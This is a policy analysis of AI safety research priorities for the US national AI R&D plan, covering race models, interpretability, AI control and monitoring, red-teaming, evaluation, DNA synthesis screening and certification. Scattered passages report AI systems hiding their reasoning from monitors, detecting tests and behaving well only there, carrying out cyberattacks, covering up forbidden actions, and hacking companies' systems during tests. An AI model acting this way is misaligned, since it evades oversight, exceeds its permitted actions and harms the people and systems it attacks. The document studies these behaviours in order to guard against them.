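Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limited how much computing power each company could spend on making AI more capable, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1 per cent. The 75 per cent is an assumption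 that Gan took from another group's scenario, so the difference between the two cases matters more than the absolute level of risk.

In Gan's model, if every company raised the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 53.6 per cent. Slowing down does far more good in the model than extra research, but a research plan can't slow companies down, so it can provide only the smaller benefit.

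Public research could still change the race indirectly by making safety methods quicker to use. In the two-company example, being careful is a disadvantage because it is slow. Suppose new methods were so quick that a company that skipped them would win only 55 per cent of the time against a careful rival, instead of 80. Against a careful rival, a company would then earn $49 billion by being careful and $44 billion by cutting safety. Against a rival that cut safety, it would earn $36 billion by being careful and $30 billion by cutting safety too. Both companies would therefore choose to be careful without a rule requiring it. This is an argument for research that makes safety methods quicker, which is a different aim from discovering new dangers.

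On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord provides for safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it has no penalties and doesn't limit speed, so each company gains as much from going faster as it did before.

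Some insiders don't expect AI companies to restrain themselves. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

### Partnership with rivals, or a lead over them

Countries can get caught in the same race. GCRI warned that competition between military adversaries could lead both sides to pursue unsafe AI, and it recommended partnerships between governments and companies as part of the answer. Domestic partnerships would help companies work towards the common good. The United States would also take part in international bodies such as the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence and the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, which GCRI wanted to include rival powers such as China "where appropriate". It hoped for a "race to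 the top", in which companies and countries compete to do good.

The current administration starts from a different view. Its August 2026 strategy for national security research describes leadership in science and technology as "itself a national security objective". The administration wants a competitive advantage in military AI and wants to protect American research from foreign theft. The international cooperation it plans is with allies and partners.

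The two-company table partly supports this view. If company A were so far ahead that it would win whatever it did, it would expect $98 billion from being careful and no more than $80 billion from cutting safety. A secure lead would therefore remove the reason to take risks, and it would also prevent a hostile government from controlling the most powerful systems.

A national lead is less useful than that. American companies race each other, so the country can be well ahead while none of its companies feels safe enough to slow down. A lead also helps only if the leader notices that it has time to spare and uses it for safety. In the race experiment, the players who had fallen behind leaned towards unsafe choices. If governments behave the same way, a growing American lead could make China less careful, and a loss of control in a Chinese laboratory could harm Americans too.

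The weakness of partnership is that a rival could take the knowledge and keep racing. How much this matters depends on the knowledge. A method for keeping an AI system under human control is worth sharing, since everyone gains if the rival uses it, but the details of a new cyberattack are not. GCRI didn't define "where appropriate", but this distinction would be a reasonable way to define it. It would be harder to apply to some control methods because they also make AI more useful to an army.

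Other people now want much more than shared forums. Hiscott and Hendrycks report the launch of Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. Under an international agreement to do so, each government would need ways to check that the other was complying. Research on those methods could start before either had agreed to anything.

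### Can public research help in time?

In 2022 CSET wrote that human-level AI was probably still decades away, which would have given publicly funded researchers plenty of time. Estimates now vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave 2050 as the date when AI will beat the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens during the century. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. The 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about when AI that keeps improving itself might arrive, how dangerous it would be and whether it is possible at all.

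Federal research is slow. An agency may need a year to write a call for proposals and choose the winners, and the grants often run for three years or more. If the most dangerous systems arrive in 2027, little of what the next plan recommends will be ready. University researchers also have less computing power than AI companies and usually can't examine the inside of the newest models. They could spend three years studying a problem that the companies have already solved, or one that no longer matters.

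The first part of this objection depends on a confident forecast. Suppose an official gives equal odds to dangerous AI arriving in 2028, 2035 and 2050, and expects a research programme to take five years. The results would have a two-in-three chance of arriving in time, so the official should cut the expected benefit by only a third. The official could also put some of the money into short projects in case 2028 is right.

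Early research may also be worth more than late research. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan assumes that knowledge gained now reduces the danger from every later and more capable system. Under this assumption, it is better to do much of the research early. Moving computing power from customers to safety research in this way lowers the chance of catastrophe in the scenario from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting danger is lower.

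Those results depend on a guess about how well safety research works. Gan chose the value that fitted the same outside scenario. At that value, a year of ordinary safety research removes almost two-thirds of the danger at every later stage. Nobody has measured an effect like that, and if the true effect is much smaller, the benefits are much smaller too.

They could be much smaller, however, and the research would still be worth paying for. On the $6.8 trillion estimate above, a programme that removed one part in 100,000 of the risk would be worth $68 million. We can't be sure that any particular programme would do even that, but it's hard to believe that a serious national effort would do less. The objection about access is stronger, since extra grants alone don't let a university examine the internals of a company's newest model.

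### Does safety research speed AI up?

Safety research and capability research overlap because an unreliable system is both dangerous and hard to sell. If researchers find a better way to train a model to follow instructions, the model becomes safer because it is less likely to do something its user didn't want. It also becomes more useful, so more people buy it and its developer has more money to build the next one. Similarly, discovering why models lose track of long tasks helps prevent accidents, and it also shows companies how to build models that can work alone for longer.

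*Safetywashing* (2024), the main attempt to measure the overlap, compared dozens of chat models' scores on common safety tests with their general capabilities. On many of the tests, the more capable models did better. A company could therefore raise its safety scores just by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress in safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

This finding helps a funding agency see which tests are poor evidence of safety work. The correlation mostly reflects greater capability raising safety scores, so it doesn't show that safety research makes AI more capable. To measure that effect, researchers would have to trace which of a set of safety findings companies later used to build more powerful models. It would be sensible for an agency to fund such a study before spending large sums on safety research itself.

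Even without such a study, we can estimate how large the spillover would have to be to cancel the benefit. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period and gets a total of 1.39, which corresponds to the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. At the racing speed, one extra month of development time lowers that total by about 0.083. Research that removed a tenth of the danger would lower it by 0.139, so it would do more harm than good only if it also brought the end of the period forward by more than about 1.7 months. This estimate is rough and depends on a model with many assumptions. A tenth is also a large reduction for any programme. For a programme that removed a hundredth of the danger, the threshold would be only about five days.

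Safety research could also backfire without making AI any more capable. In the two-company example, if cutting safety were more dangerous, with a 40 per cent chance of disaster when just one company did it, a company that cut safety while its rival was careful would expect $48 billion. Being careful would bring $49 billion, so two careful companies would have no reason to change. If researchers then made careless development less risky and returned the danger to its original levels, cutting safety alone would again be worth $64 billion. Both companies would cut safety, and the chance of disaster would rise from 2 per cent to 40 per cent.

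These problems are reasons to choose topics carefully. Research looks safest when companies can't easily use it to improve their products, as with methods for detecting that a model is deceiving its developers. The same is true of research that lowers the cost of careful development relative to careless development. Research looks worst when its main result is a more capable model that happens to score well on a safety test.

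The plan then in force called for federal research towards "general purpose" and "human-like" AI. CSET recommended that the government be cautious about funding such capabilities. It wanted agencies to treat work on alignment, and on specifying a system's goals correctly, as "strong prerequisites" for any project with a realistic chance of producing such a system. It wrote that the plan shouldn't commit the country to technologies that might not serve humanity's interests or might be hard to use reliably.

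One objection to federal caution is that it no longer makes much difference, because private companies would keep racing to build general-purpose AI with their own money even if the government funded none of it. Caution could even do harm if it kept university researchers away from the systems they most need to study.

That reply is persuasive about speed, but CSET was asking what agencies should fund first, and public money that adds nothing to the race can do more good elsewhere. The practical obstacle is deciding what the caution applies to. CSET observed that large language models were already general-purpose in that people could use them for many tasks, and it advised the government to rethink any part of the plan that relied on a clear division between narrow and general systems. By late 2026, a rule against funding general-purpose AI would cover a large part of the field.

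The AI Action Plan of 2025, by contrast, calls for investment in research that could lead to new kinds of AI. An agency could follow both recommendations by asking applicants who propose a new kind of system how they would tell whether it was pursuing the goals they gave it, and funding the work of answering that question first.

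## What safety research has been recommended, and how far along is it?

It is often hard to tell whether an AI system is pursuing the goals its developers gave it. Much of the safety research that commenters recommend for the national plan would make this easier, by looking inside models or testing them better. Other recommended research would protect AI systems from attackers and the public from people who use AI to break into a hospital's computers or make a dangerous virus.

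### Three answers to the 2025 request

Three policy research groups that answered the government's 2025 request for comments had different ideas about what "safety" should cover.

In *Response to Request for Information*, Hopkins and Inglesby (2025) of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security supported the goals of the 2023 plan but wanted its safety strategy to concentrate on high-consequence threats, above all biological ones. They thought safety restrictions should be "narrowly focused" on national security so that American research could compete with other countries', and said China was already taking this approach. They also wanted safety to become "a core function of federal R&D", with the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) sharing some of its findings with the wider research effort.

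The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warns in its *Response to OSTP RFI* that hostile governments may use AI against the United States and target American research, and that more autonomous systems may deceive people or pursue the wrong goals. IAPS drew on its own survey of 53 experts, which covered 105 areas of reliability and security research. The experts scored the areas they knew for importance and for how much progress $10 million could buy.

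*Securing America's AI Future* (2025), from the defence think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reported that US firms invested about $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, almost 12 times as much as Chinese firms. CNAS still expected US firms to neglect some research, including work they have no commercial reason to publish.

| Submission | Main dangers | Research requested |
|---|---|---|
| Hopkins and Inglesby | Biological and other high-consequence threats | Faster outbreak detection, vaccines and antiviral drugs; safety as a core part of federal AI research |
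| IAPS | Hostile states; AI that deceives or is misaligned | Model assessments; secure supply chains and infrastructure; monitoring of rivals' AI; safe systems of many agents |
| CNAS | AI too opaque or unreliable for national security work | Robustness; interpretability; evaluation; computing for researchers; AI in biotechnology |

All three presented their proposals as ways to keep America's lead in AI, which was also how the government had framed its request. Their differences matter most for general methods. A better way to look inside a model could help against biological, cyber and military threats, but an agency working from a short list of threats might not fund it because it isn't specific to any of them. An agency could read Hopkins and Inglesby's advice as a reason to give general methods less funding, though they didn't ask for that.

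The government has since published its own agenda. The AI Action Plan directed DARPA to launch a programme on interpretability, control and robustness with NSF and CAISI. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets university teams five challenges in each of these fields, following a workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA argues that companies underfund this work because it has no immediate commercial payoff. Teams are to get models and computing power on the scale that AI companies use, which would partly solve the access problem. NSF said that the programme would launch in summer 2026 and that a nonprofit would run it.

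### Looking inside a model and steering it

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to choose its next word. People can't tell what these numbers represent just by reading them, so interpretability researchers try to find out.

Researchers can also steer the model by changing the numbers. In one simple method, they average the activations for sentences with some property, such as being in French, and subtract the average for similar sentences without it. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but with only two, the averages might be (5, 2) and (1, 2), and the difference would be (4, 0). Adding this difference to the activations while the model runs should push it towards French, and subtracting it should push it away. Either change can have side effects.

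Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that people don't use AI in many safety-critical settings because nobody can set firm limits on its behaviour. The law is sometimes an obstacle too, for example where lenders must be able to explain mortgage decisions. CNAS argues that the opacity of AI systems creates risks for national security agencies and holds back the use of AI in government. These obstacles give companies a commercial reason to fund interpretability research. The case for public funding is therefore strongest for work that would take too long for a company to fund, or whose results a company would keep to itself.

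For years, many researchers hoped to identify all of a model's components and explain how they produce its behaviour. Two of the leading company teams have moved away from that goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to safety problems on which it could measure progress. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave the example of Anthropic's study of a Claude model's awareness that it was being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

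Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now favours research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and had more urgent work.

Part of that work is needed because the models have changed. Safety staff often look for trouble by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The other urgent task is to explain why Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

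One newer method translates activations into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe it:

1. Researchers take an activation from the model they want to study.
2. A copy of that model writes a description of the activation.
3. A second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation.
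4. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the more the training process rewards both copies.

Leaving something important out of a description makes the third step harder, so training should make the descriptions more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it did in three Claude models. Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. AI agents using the method also beat the alternatives at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

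But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. The two copies could in principle learn wording that helps to reconstruct the numbers but misleads a human reader, so Anthropic checked its findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that some of the monitors Anthropic runs in production are now built on tools of this kind, but that the tools aren't reliable enough to be the main defence. Anthropic has released its code and trained versions for popular open models, which lets universities test the method.

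DARPA's agenda states that interpretability methods "do not currently scale" and that many show only a correlation between a feature and an answer. DARPA wants methods that identify causes well enough to predict how a model will behave under stress. It also warns that automated explanations may be fluent but wrong, which would lead people to trust a system too much.

The companies' change of direction partly strengthens the case for public funding, because a three-to-five-year national plan can support work that a company planning 18 months ahead won't. But the change is also a reason for caution, because these teams had better access to advanced models than almost any university and still found the goal too hard or too slow to reach. The next plan should probably fund some long-term work on open models and put more money into methods whose results researchers can check.

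### Control when a model goes wrong

DARPA distinguishes two ways a model can fail to do what people intended. First, developers may give it the wrong goal. For example, a team that also cares about wait times on remote farms might train an ambulance system only to cut the average wait. Second, the model may learn something that works in training but fails elsewhere. If the nearest hospital was always the best choice in the training city, the system might learn to pick the nearest one, and then send a heart patient to a small rural clinic.

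One of DARPA's challenges is to build models that detect the limits of their competence and request help when the stakes are high. In 2022 CSET addressed the same problem from the user's side, recommending research on "trust calibration" tools, which show people how far to rely on a system in different circumstances. It thought these tools were particularly important for the armed forces.

DARPA also wants containment that works even if an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, is untrustworthy. One option is a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files, tools and networks the agent can reach. Approving every action in advance would be safer but slow. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each check takes two seconds, the checks add more than five and a half hours. If only the riskiest 1 per cent need approval, the delay falls to just over three minutes,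 and a monitor can examine the other actions afterwards. This works only if the containment system correctly identifies the risky actions.

Monitoring techniques need more research. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute, many are new, researchers poorly understand their limits, and some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops.

### Robustness against attack

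An attacker might alter an AI system's inputs or tamper with its training data. Researchers practise red-teaming, which means attacking their own systems to find weaknesses before others do, and then try to build defences.

In 2022 CSET complained that many researchers were studying unrealistic attackers, often assuming that an attacker had full access to a model or could easily change all its training data. Real attackers usually have less access, and some use much simpler methods. CSET called for more research under realistic conditions and more cooperation between AI researchers and cybersecurity staff.

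It also recommended a shared system for rating the severity of AI weaknesses, similar to the one security teams use for ordinary software flaws. The rating would depend on the circumstances, since a fault that makes a model misidentify what is in an image is a nuisance in a photo app but could be fatal in a vehicle.

DARPA's 2026 challenges illustrate how much harder the problem has become. Attackers can now use AI to probe a system thousands of times a second and learn from its responses. DARPA thinks developers probably can't guarantee that training data from across the internet is clean, so it wants models that stay reliable even if some of the data is bad. It also wants to protect models that keep learning while in use. DARPA asserts that the benefits of such models outweigh their risks, although the research ought to help test that.

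IAPS's submission emphasized systems in which many agents interact more than the other two did. An earlier response, IAPS (2025), lists this among the gaps that companies overlook. Each company can test its own agent, but nobody is clearly responsible for what happens when that agent interacts with a rival's. IAPS researchers asked for work on the subject again after the Action Plan came out. One of DARPA's 15 challenges now covers it, though the focus is mainly on defending groups of agents against an attacker.

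Companies are making progress on red-teaming. Hundreds of people take part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. In February 2026 the company set out to build an internal method that would find these weaknesses at least as well. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after building an automated system and comparing it with bounties that tested the biological safeguards between April and September.

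This was a clear goal with a deadline, which is rare in safety research. But Anthropic judged its own success, and finding a weakness does not fix it. The result also applies only to one company's safeguards. CNAS wanted federal agencies to fund riskier projects that could bring fundamental advances in robustness. Public money would add most in those projects or in methods that smaller developers could share.

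### Does a test predict behaviour in use?

CSET found in 2022 that developers often test AI in clean, laboratory-like conditions and discover problems only after people start using it. It recommended measuring what matters to the user. For AI that helps maintain vehicles, for example, the time each repair takes is more informative than how accurately the system predicts which repairs a vehicle needs.

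CSET also warned that averages can hide poor performance in unusual conditions. Suppose a team tests its ambulance system on 900 ordinary calls and 100 calls during storms. The system gives good advice on 95 per cent of the ordinary calls and 60 per cent of the storm calls, so its overall score is 91.5 per cent. That score looks safe, even though the system often fails during storms, when the city needs it most. Reporting the two scores separately would let the city know to switch the system off in storms.

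Four years later, DARPA makes much the same complaint, that results from today's fixed tests "do not credibly predict real-world performance". More capable models are also harder to test because they may detect that they are being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real tasks, but detects 80 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. In 1,000 tests it would misbehave about twice. The testers would report a rate of 0.2 per cent, a fifth of the true rate, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

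Testing cannot easily rule out rare disasters, even if a model never detects that it is being tested. If a system fails once in every *N* uses on average, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − 1/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to about 5 per cent when *n* is three times *N*. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use. No one can do this for every important task, so DARPA wants better ways to estimate the risk of rare catastrophic failures.

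Researchers have built tools that make testing faster and more realistic. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes Bloom, an open-source tool for automated behaviour tests, and a new version of Petri, an auditing tool, with 70 more scenarios and changes that make it harder for models to recognise a test. Anthropic also found that its pre-release checks can catch a model that researchers have trained to sabotage the company overtly, though covert sabotage would be harder to catch.

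Judging AI that knows more than its examiners is harder. DARPA includes this among its challenges because AI is beginning to surpass experts in some scientific work, where the right answer may not be known for years. One approach is to have other AI systems check the work, and to test those systems too. For example, researchers could insert 50 known errors into a set of scientific papers and count how many an AI judge finds. A judge that finds 45 might be useful, but it could still be poor at spotting kinds of errors that nobody thought to insert.

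The 2025 commenters broadly agreed that the science of AI evaluation needs public support. IAPS made model assessments part of its first goal. R Street, a free-market think tank, asked for reliable measures of AI security because organisations now use inconsistent ones. CNAS argued that the government can offer neutrality, continuity and access to classified information, and that long-term work on evaluation has uncertain commercial rewards. ITIF wanted research on which methods make a system more reliable. That research depends on good evaluation, since an agency that uses a poor measure will also choose the wrong improvements.

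Kraprayoon (2025), in a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, gives an economic reason for the same work. Companies and government agencies need to know that AI tools are reliable and secure before they can benefit fully from them. CSET also recommends standards for judging when a system is mature enough to use, because a company may release a system before it is ready.

### Biosecurity and orders for synthetic DNA

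Laboratories routinely order custom DNA online, and some now make it themselves with benchtop machines. Scientists use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines and drugs, but someone could also use it to make a dangerous virus. AI might give such a person the knowledge but not the DNA, so screening orders can help wherever the knowledge came from. There is therefore still a case for screening, even though mid-2025 models gave beginners no significant help in the laboratory in Hong and colleagues' trial.

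When a supplier receives an order, it compares the sequence with databases of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. An expert reviews any possible match, considering what the sequence does and why the customer might need it. The supplier also checks who the customer is and keeps records. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 federal framework asked manufacturers of benchtop machines to build this screening into them.

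Better screening software can make these checks cheaper as well as safer. If a supplier handles 100,000 orders a year and its software wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, staff have to review about 1,000 harmless orders. At half an hour each, the reviews take 500 hours, about three months' work for one person. If researchers cut the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent without missing more dangerous orders, the reviews would take 50 hours.

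Hopkins and Inglesby wanted the plan's safety strategy to focus mainly on biosecurity. Besides prevention, they asked for investment in computing, data, skilled people and capital, which they argued could speed up outbreak detection and the development of vaccines and antiviral drugs. CNAS also recommended AI research in biotechnology, but mainly for its benefits in medicine and manufacturing. The same grant could sometimes satisfy both groups. Prevention has the stronger case for public money, because a new method for designing vaccines has commercial value, while a DNA supplier earns nothing extra by stopping an attack.

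Federal policy on screening has changed several times:

| Date | Federal measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | First guidance for DNA suppliers | Voluntary |
| October 2023 | Revised guidance, covering more kinds of genetic material and benchtop machines | Voluntary |
| April 2024 | OSTP screening framework | A condition of federal funding for life sciences |
| May 2025 | Executive order on biological research | Agencies must revise or replace the framework |
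| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Calls for enforcement and a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers |
| November 2026 | National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening | Federally funded researchers must buy from approved suppliers |

The Federal Register (2023) attributes the 2023 revision to the spread of benchtop machines and to new techniques for converting one type of genetic material into another. The 2024 framework went further by requiring researchers to buy from suppliers that attested to following its rules, but only if the researchers had federal life-sciences grants.

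The 2025 executive order left the framework's status unclear. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) says that the order revoked the funding requirements and left the future of screening uncertain. But the Wilson Center wrote in its August 2026 audit that the framework already applied to federal life-sciences funding. In September, the health department's preparedness office (ASPR) still had a notice on its web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* saying that agencies would revise or replace the framework.

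As of 27 August 2026, the Wilson Center had found no replacement with the enforcement that the Action Plan called for. It had also found no OSTP-convened system for suppliers to share information about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers. The Center noted that some of this work might not be public.

The replacement rules on synthetic DNA came out on 5 November. According to a Chinese newspaper's summary of a report in *Science*, 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it from officially approved suppliers, who must verify customers' identities and screen their orders. The government will phase in the rules over 340 days, until October 2027. It is unclear whether suppliers now have a way to warn each other about suspicious customers.

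Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed it but pointed out that it covers only researchers with federal funding. He hopes the policy will push suppliers to apply the requirements to all their customers. NIST has to do much of the work in a short time, and Endy doubted it would get enough money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

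Only Congress can extend the screening requirement to everyone. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the policy is workable and that the text of a wider law already exists. The heads of major AI companies and prominent scientists have asked for mandatory screening and record-keeping in GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds support in both parties and in the industry, but lists deadlock in Congress among the obstacles. Hopkins also thinks foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers.

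Researchers will need to measure whether these safeguards work. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, proposes targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026). More than 80 per cent of DNA suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate customers would still be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily. The last target matters because slow or expensive screening would delay the vaccine research that Hopkins and Inglesby want to speed up.

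### Defending software and infrastructure

AI can find software flaws for attackers and for the people who want to fix them. In a request in the Federal Register (2025), the government asked about AI for cybersecurity beyond "commercial use", which suggests that officials saw a gap in what companies provide.

In 2022, CSET gave the shortage of public data for research on intrusion detection as an example of such a gap. In 1998 and 1999, DARPA simulated attacks on computer networks to produce large datasets. Researchers used the data to develop ways of detecting intruders, which helped lead to methods that many companies use today. But so few other public datasets followed that most research on intrusion detection still relied on DARPA's in the late 2010s. Companies rarely publish their own data because it could reveal details of their networks or help competitors.

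CSET acknowledged that large security companies may already have enough data, in which case a new public dataset would do little to improve intrusion detection. It was more hopeful about simulated networks in which AI systems could practise defence. The history suggests that agencies should budget for updating datasets, since an old one can shape research for two decades.

CSET also proposed studying whether AI models should come with a "software bill of materials", a list of their components. If somebody finds a flaw in a shared component, a hospital with such a list can quickly check whether its system is affected. DARPA's challenges now go further and call for a verifiable record of an AI system from training to deployment, including any parts that other AI agents wrote. This is still a research challenge in 2026, which suggests that CSET's question remains open.

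IAPS made the security of AI supply chains and infrastructure one of its four goals. Its researchers later urged DARPA to fund work on secure hardware for military and intelligence data centres, which the Action Plan recommends protecting against the most capable hostile states. The Wilson Center reports that NIST has published a first draft on threats to AI data centres, with basic recommendations. IAPS also wanted methods for monitoring rivals' AI. CAISI has begun to evaluate Chinese models, including Kimi K3, whose cyber capabilities it examined in a preliminary study with Britain's AI Security Institute.

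Formal verification could eliminate some software flaws. Engineers state precisely what a program must always or never do, then produce a mathematical proof, which a computer can check, that the program meets these requirements. For example, they might prove that a program controlling a pump never runs it above a set pressure. This used to take so much expert work that it was impractical for most projects. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that language models are making it feasible on a much larger scale. However, the proof covers only the requirements the engineers wrote down, so the pump could still fail if they chose the wrong pressure.

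Anthropic has also launched an opt-in service that looks for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can use. CSET had recommended public funding to secure such software, since many companies depend on it and none has to pay for it. Projects also need people to fix the flaws that are found. If an AI system reports 40 real flaws a week and a project's volunteers can fix ten, 300 will be waiting after ten weeks. For projects like that, a grant to pay people to repair and test the code would probably help more than another tool for finding flaws.

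## What can testing, standards and certification contribute?

A city that wants to buy an ambulance dispatch system can't see how carefully the developer built it. In its 2022 comments on Strategy 6 of the national plan, which covers standards and benchmarks, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) proposed certification to close this gap between what developers and buyers know. An outside body would check the developer's work and vouch for it to people who can't check it themselves.

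### From a score to a certificate

In the earlier test, the ambulance system scored 91.5 per cent overall but only 60 per cent on the 100 storm calls. Both scores are for one version of the system, tested on one set of 1,000 calls.

The calls become a benchmark when other developers test their systems on them under the same rules, which lets the city compare products. With only 100 storm calls, however, a score of 60 per cent is consistent with a true rate of about 50 to 70 per cent, so a rival that scores 65 may be no better. Even the best system on the benchmark may not be good enough to use.

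A standard adds an agreed requirement. If experts require a dispatch system to score at least 90 per cent overall, this one passes, but if they also require 80 per cent in storms, it fails on the same measurements. The people who write the standard therefore make much of the judgement, and a company has a lot to gain from influencing what they write.

A certificate records that a product or organisation met a standard on a particular date. Under the weaker standard, an honest assessor would certify the ambulance system even though it would still give callers bad advice two times in five during storms.

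### How a safer product loses its market

GCRI argued that certification reduces "information asymmetries" between people inside an organisation and outsiders who want to know whether it follows good practice. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the example of second-hand cars to explain why such asymmetries can ruin a market.

Suppose 20 developers each have one diagnostic program to sell to a hospital. Ten of the programs are safe, and each costs $80,000 to supply and is worth $100,000 to a hospital. The other ten are unsafe, and each costs $30,000 to supply and is worth $40,000. Hospitals will pay whatever they think a program is worth.

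If hospitals can't tell the programs apart, they will offer the average value, $70,000. The developers of safe programs lose $10,000 on every sale at that price, so they leave the market. Hospitals then realise that only unsafe programs remain and cut their offer to $40,000, even though they would have paid $100,000 for a safe program.

Now suppose developers can apply for a certificate that costs $5,000. If assessors never made mistakes, a safe program would sell for $100,000 and earn its developer $15,000. If all 20 developers apply, and assessors pass every safe program and two of the unsafe ones, a certified program is worth $90,000 on average, and the developers of safe programs still make $5,000 each. But if assessors pass five of the unsafe programs, the average falls to $80,000. A safe program costs $85,000 with its certificate, so the developers of safe programs leave the market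 again. In this market, the certificate stops keeping safe programs on sale once assessors pass more than a third of the unsafe ones.

A certificate can therefore be useful without being perfect. But hospitals would also need to know how often the assessors are wrong, which is why other bodies accredit assessors and check their work.

The example works because hospitals suffer when a program is unsafe. A hospital has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger make a virus, since most of the harm would fall on other people. For catastrophic risks, the demand for certificates has to come from someone else, such as a government that buys only certified models, an insurer that charges more for uncertified ones, or a legislature that bans uncertified ones. Voluntary certification looks weak for these risks. GCRI noted that certification can be public or private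 and voluntary or mandatory, but it didn't discuss which kind would work for catastrophic risk.

### Appliances, factories and buildings

GCRI gave three examples of certification that is already widespread.

| Scheme | What an assessor checks | What a buyer may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Star, for appliances | Energy use in a set test | How the appliance performs in an unusual home |
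| LEED, for buildings | Features of the design and construction | How much energy the occupants will use |
| ISO 9001, for companies | Whether the company has procedures for managing quality and follows them | Whether a particular product is any good |

Energy Star is the easiest of these to run. A laboratory can measure a fridge's electricity use, the fridge in the shop is the same as the one tested, and the buyer saves money. Even so, in *Energy Star Program* (2010), the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, describes submitting 20 fictitious products and winning approval for 15, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. The scheme had relied heavily on manufacturers' reports about their own products. It now requires independent certification.

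LEED's record on saving energy is mixed. Newsham, Mancini and Birt's *Do LEED-certified buildings save energy? Yes, but…* (2009) compared 100 certified buildings with similar conventional ones. On average, the certified buildings used 18 to 39 per cent less energy per unit of floor area, but roughly a third used more than their conventional counterparts. A city that required LEED for all its new offices would probably save energy overall, but someone buying a single certified office could still get one that uses more energy than a similar conventional building.

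ISO/IEC 42001, a close relative of ISO 9001 for AI, has existed since December 2023. Anthropic obtained a certificate under it in January 2025. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The certificate covers how Anthropic manages AI, and a company with good procedures can still build a model that misbehaves, so the disclosure doesn't show that the certificate was wrong.

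The comparison with AI fails mainly because AI changes so quickly. ISO certificates usually last three years, with yearly checks. A developer that released a model every four months would release nine models in those three years. Certifying the company would be more manageable than certifying each model, which would require a new assessment every four months, but it would give buyers less information.

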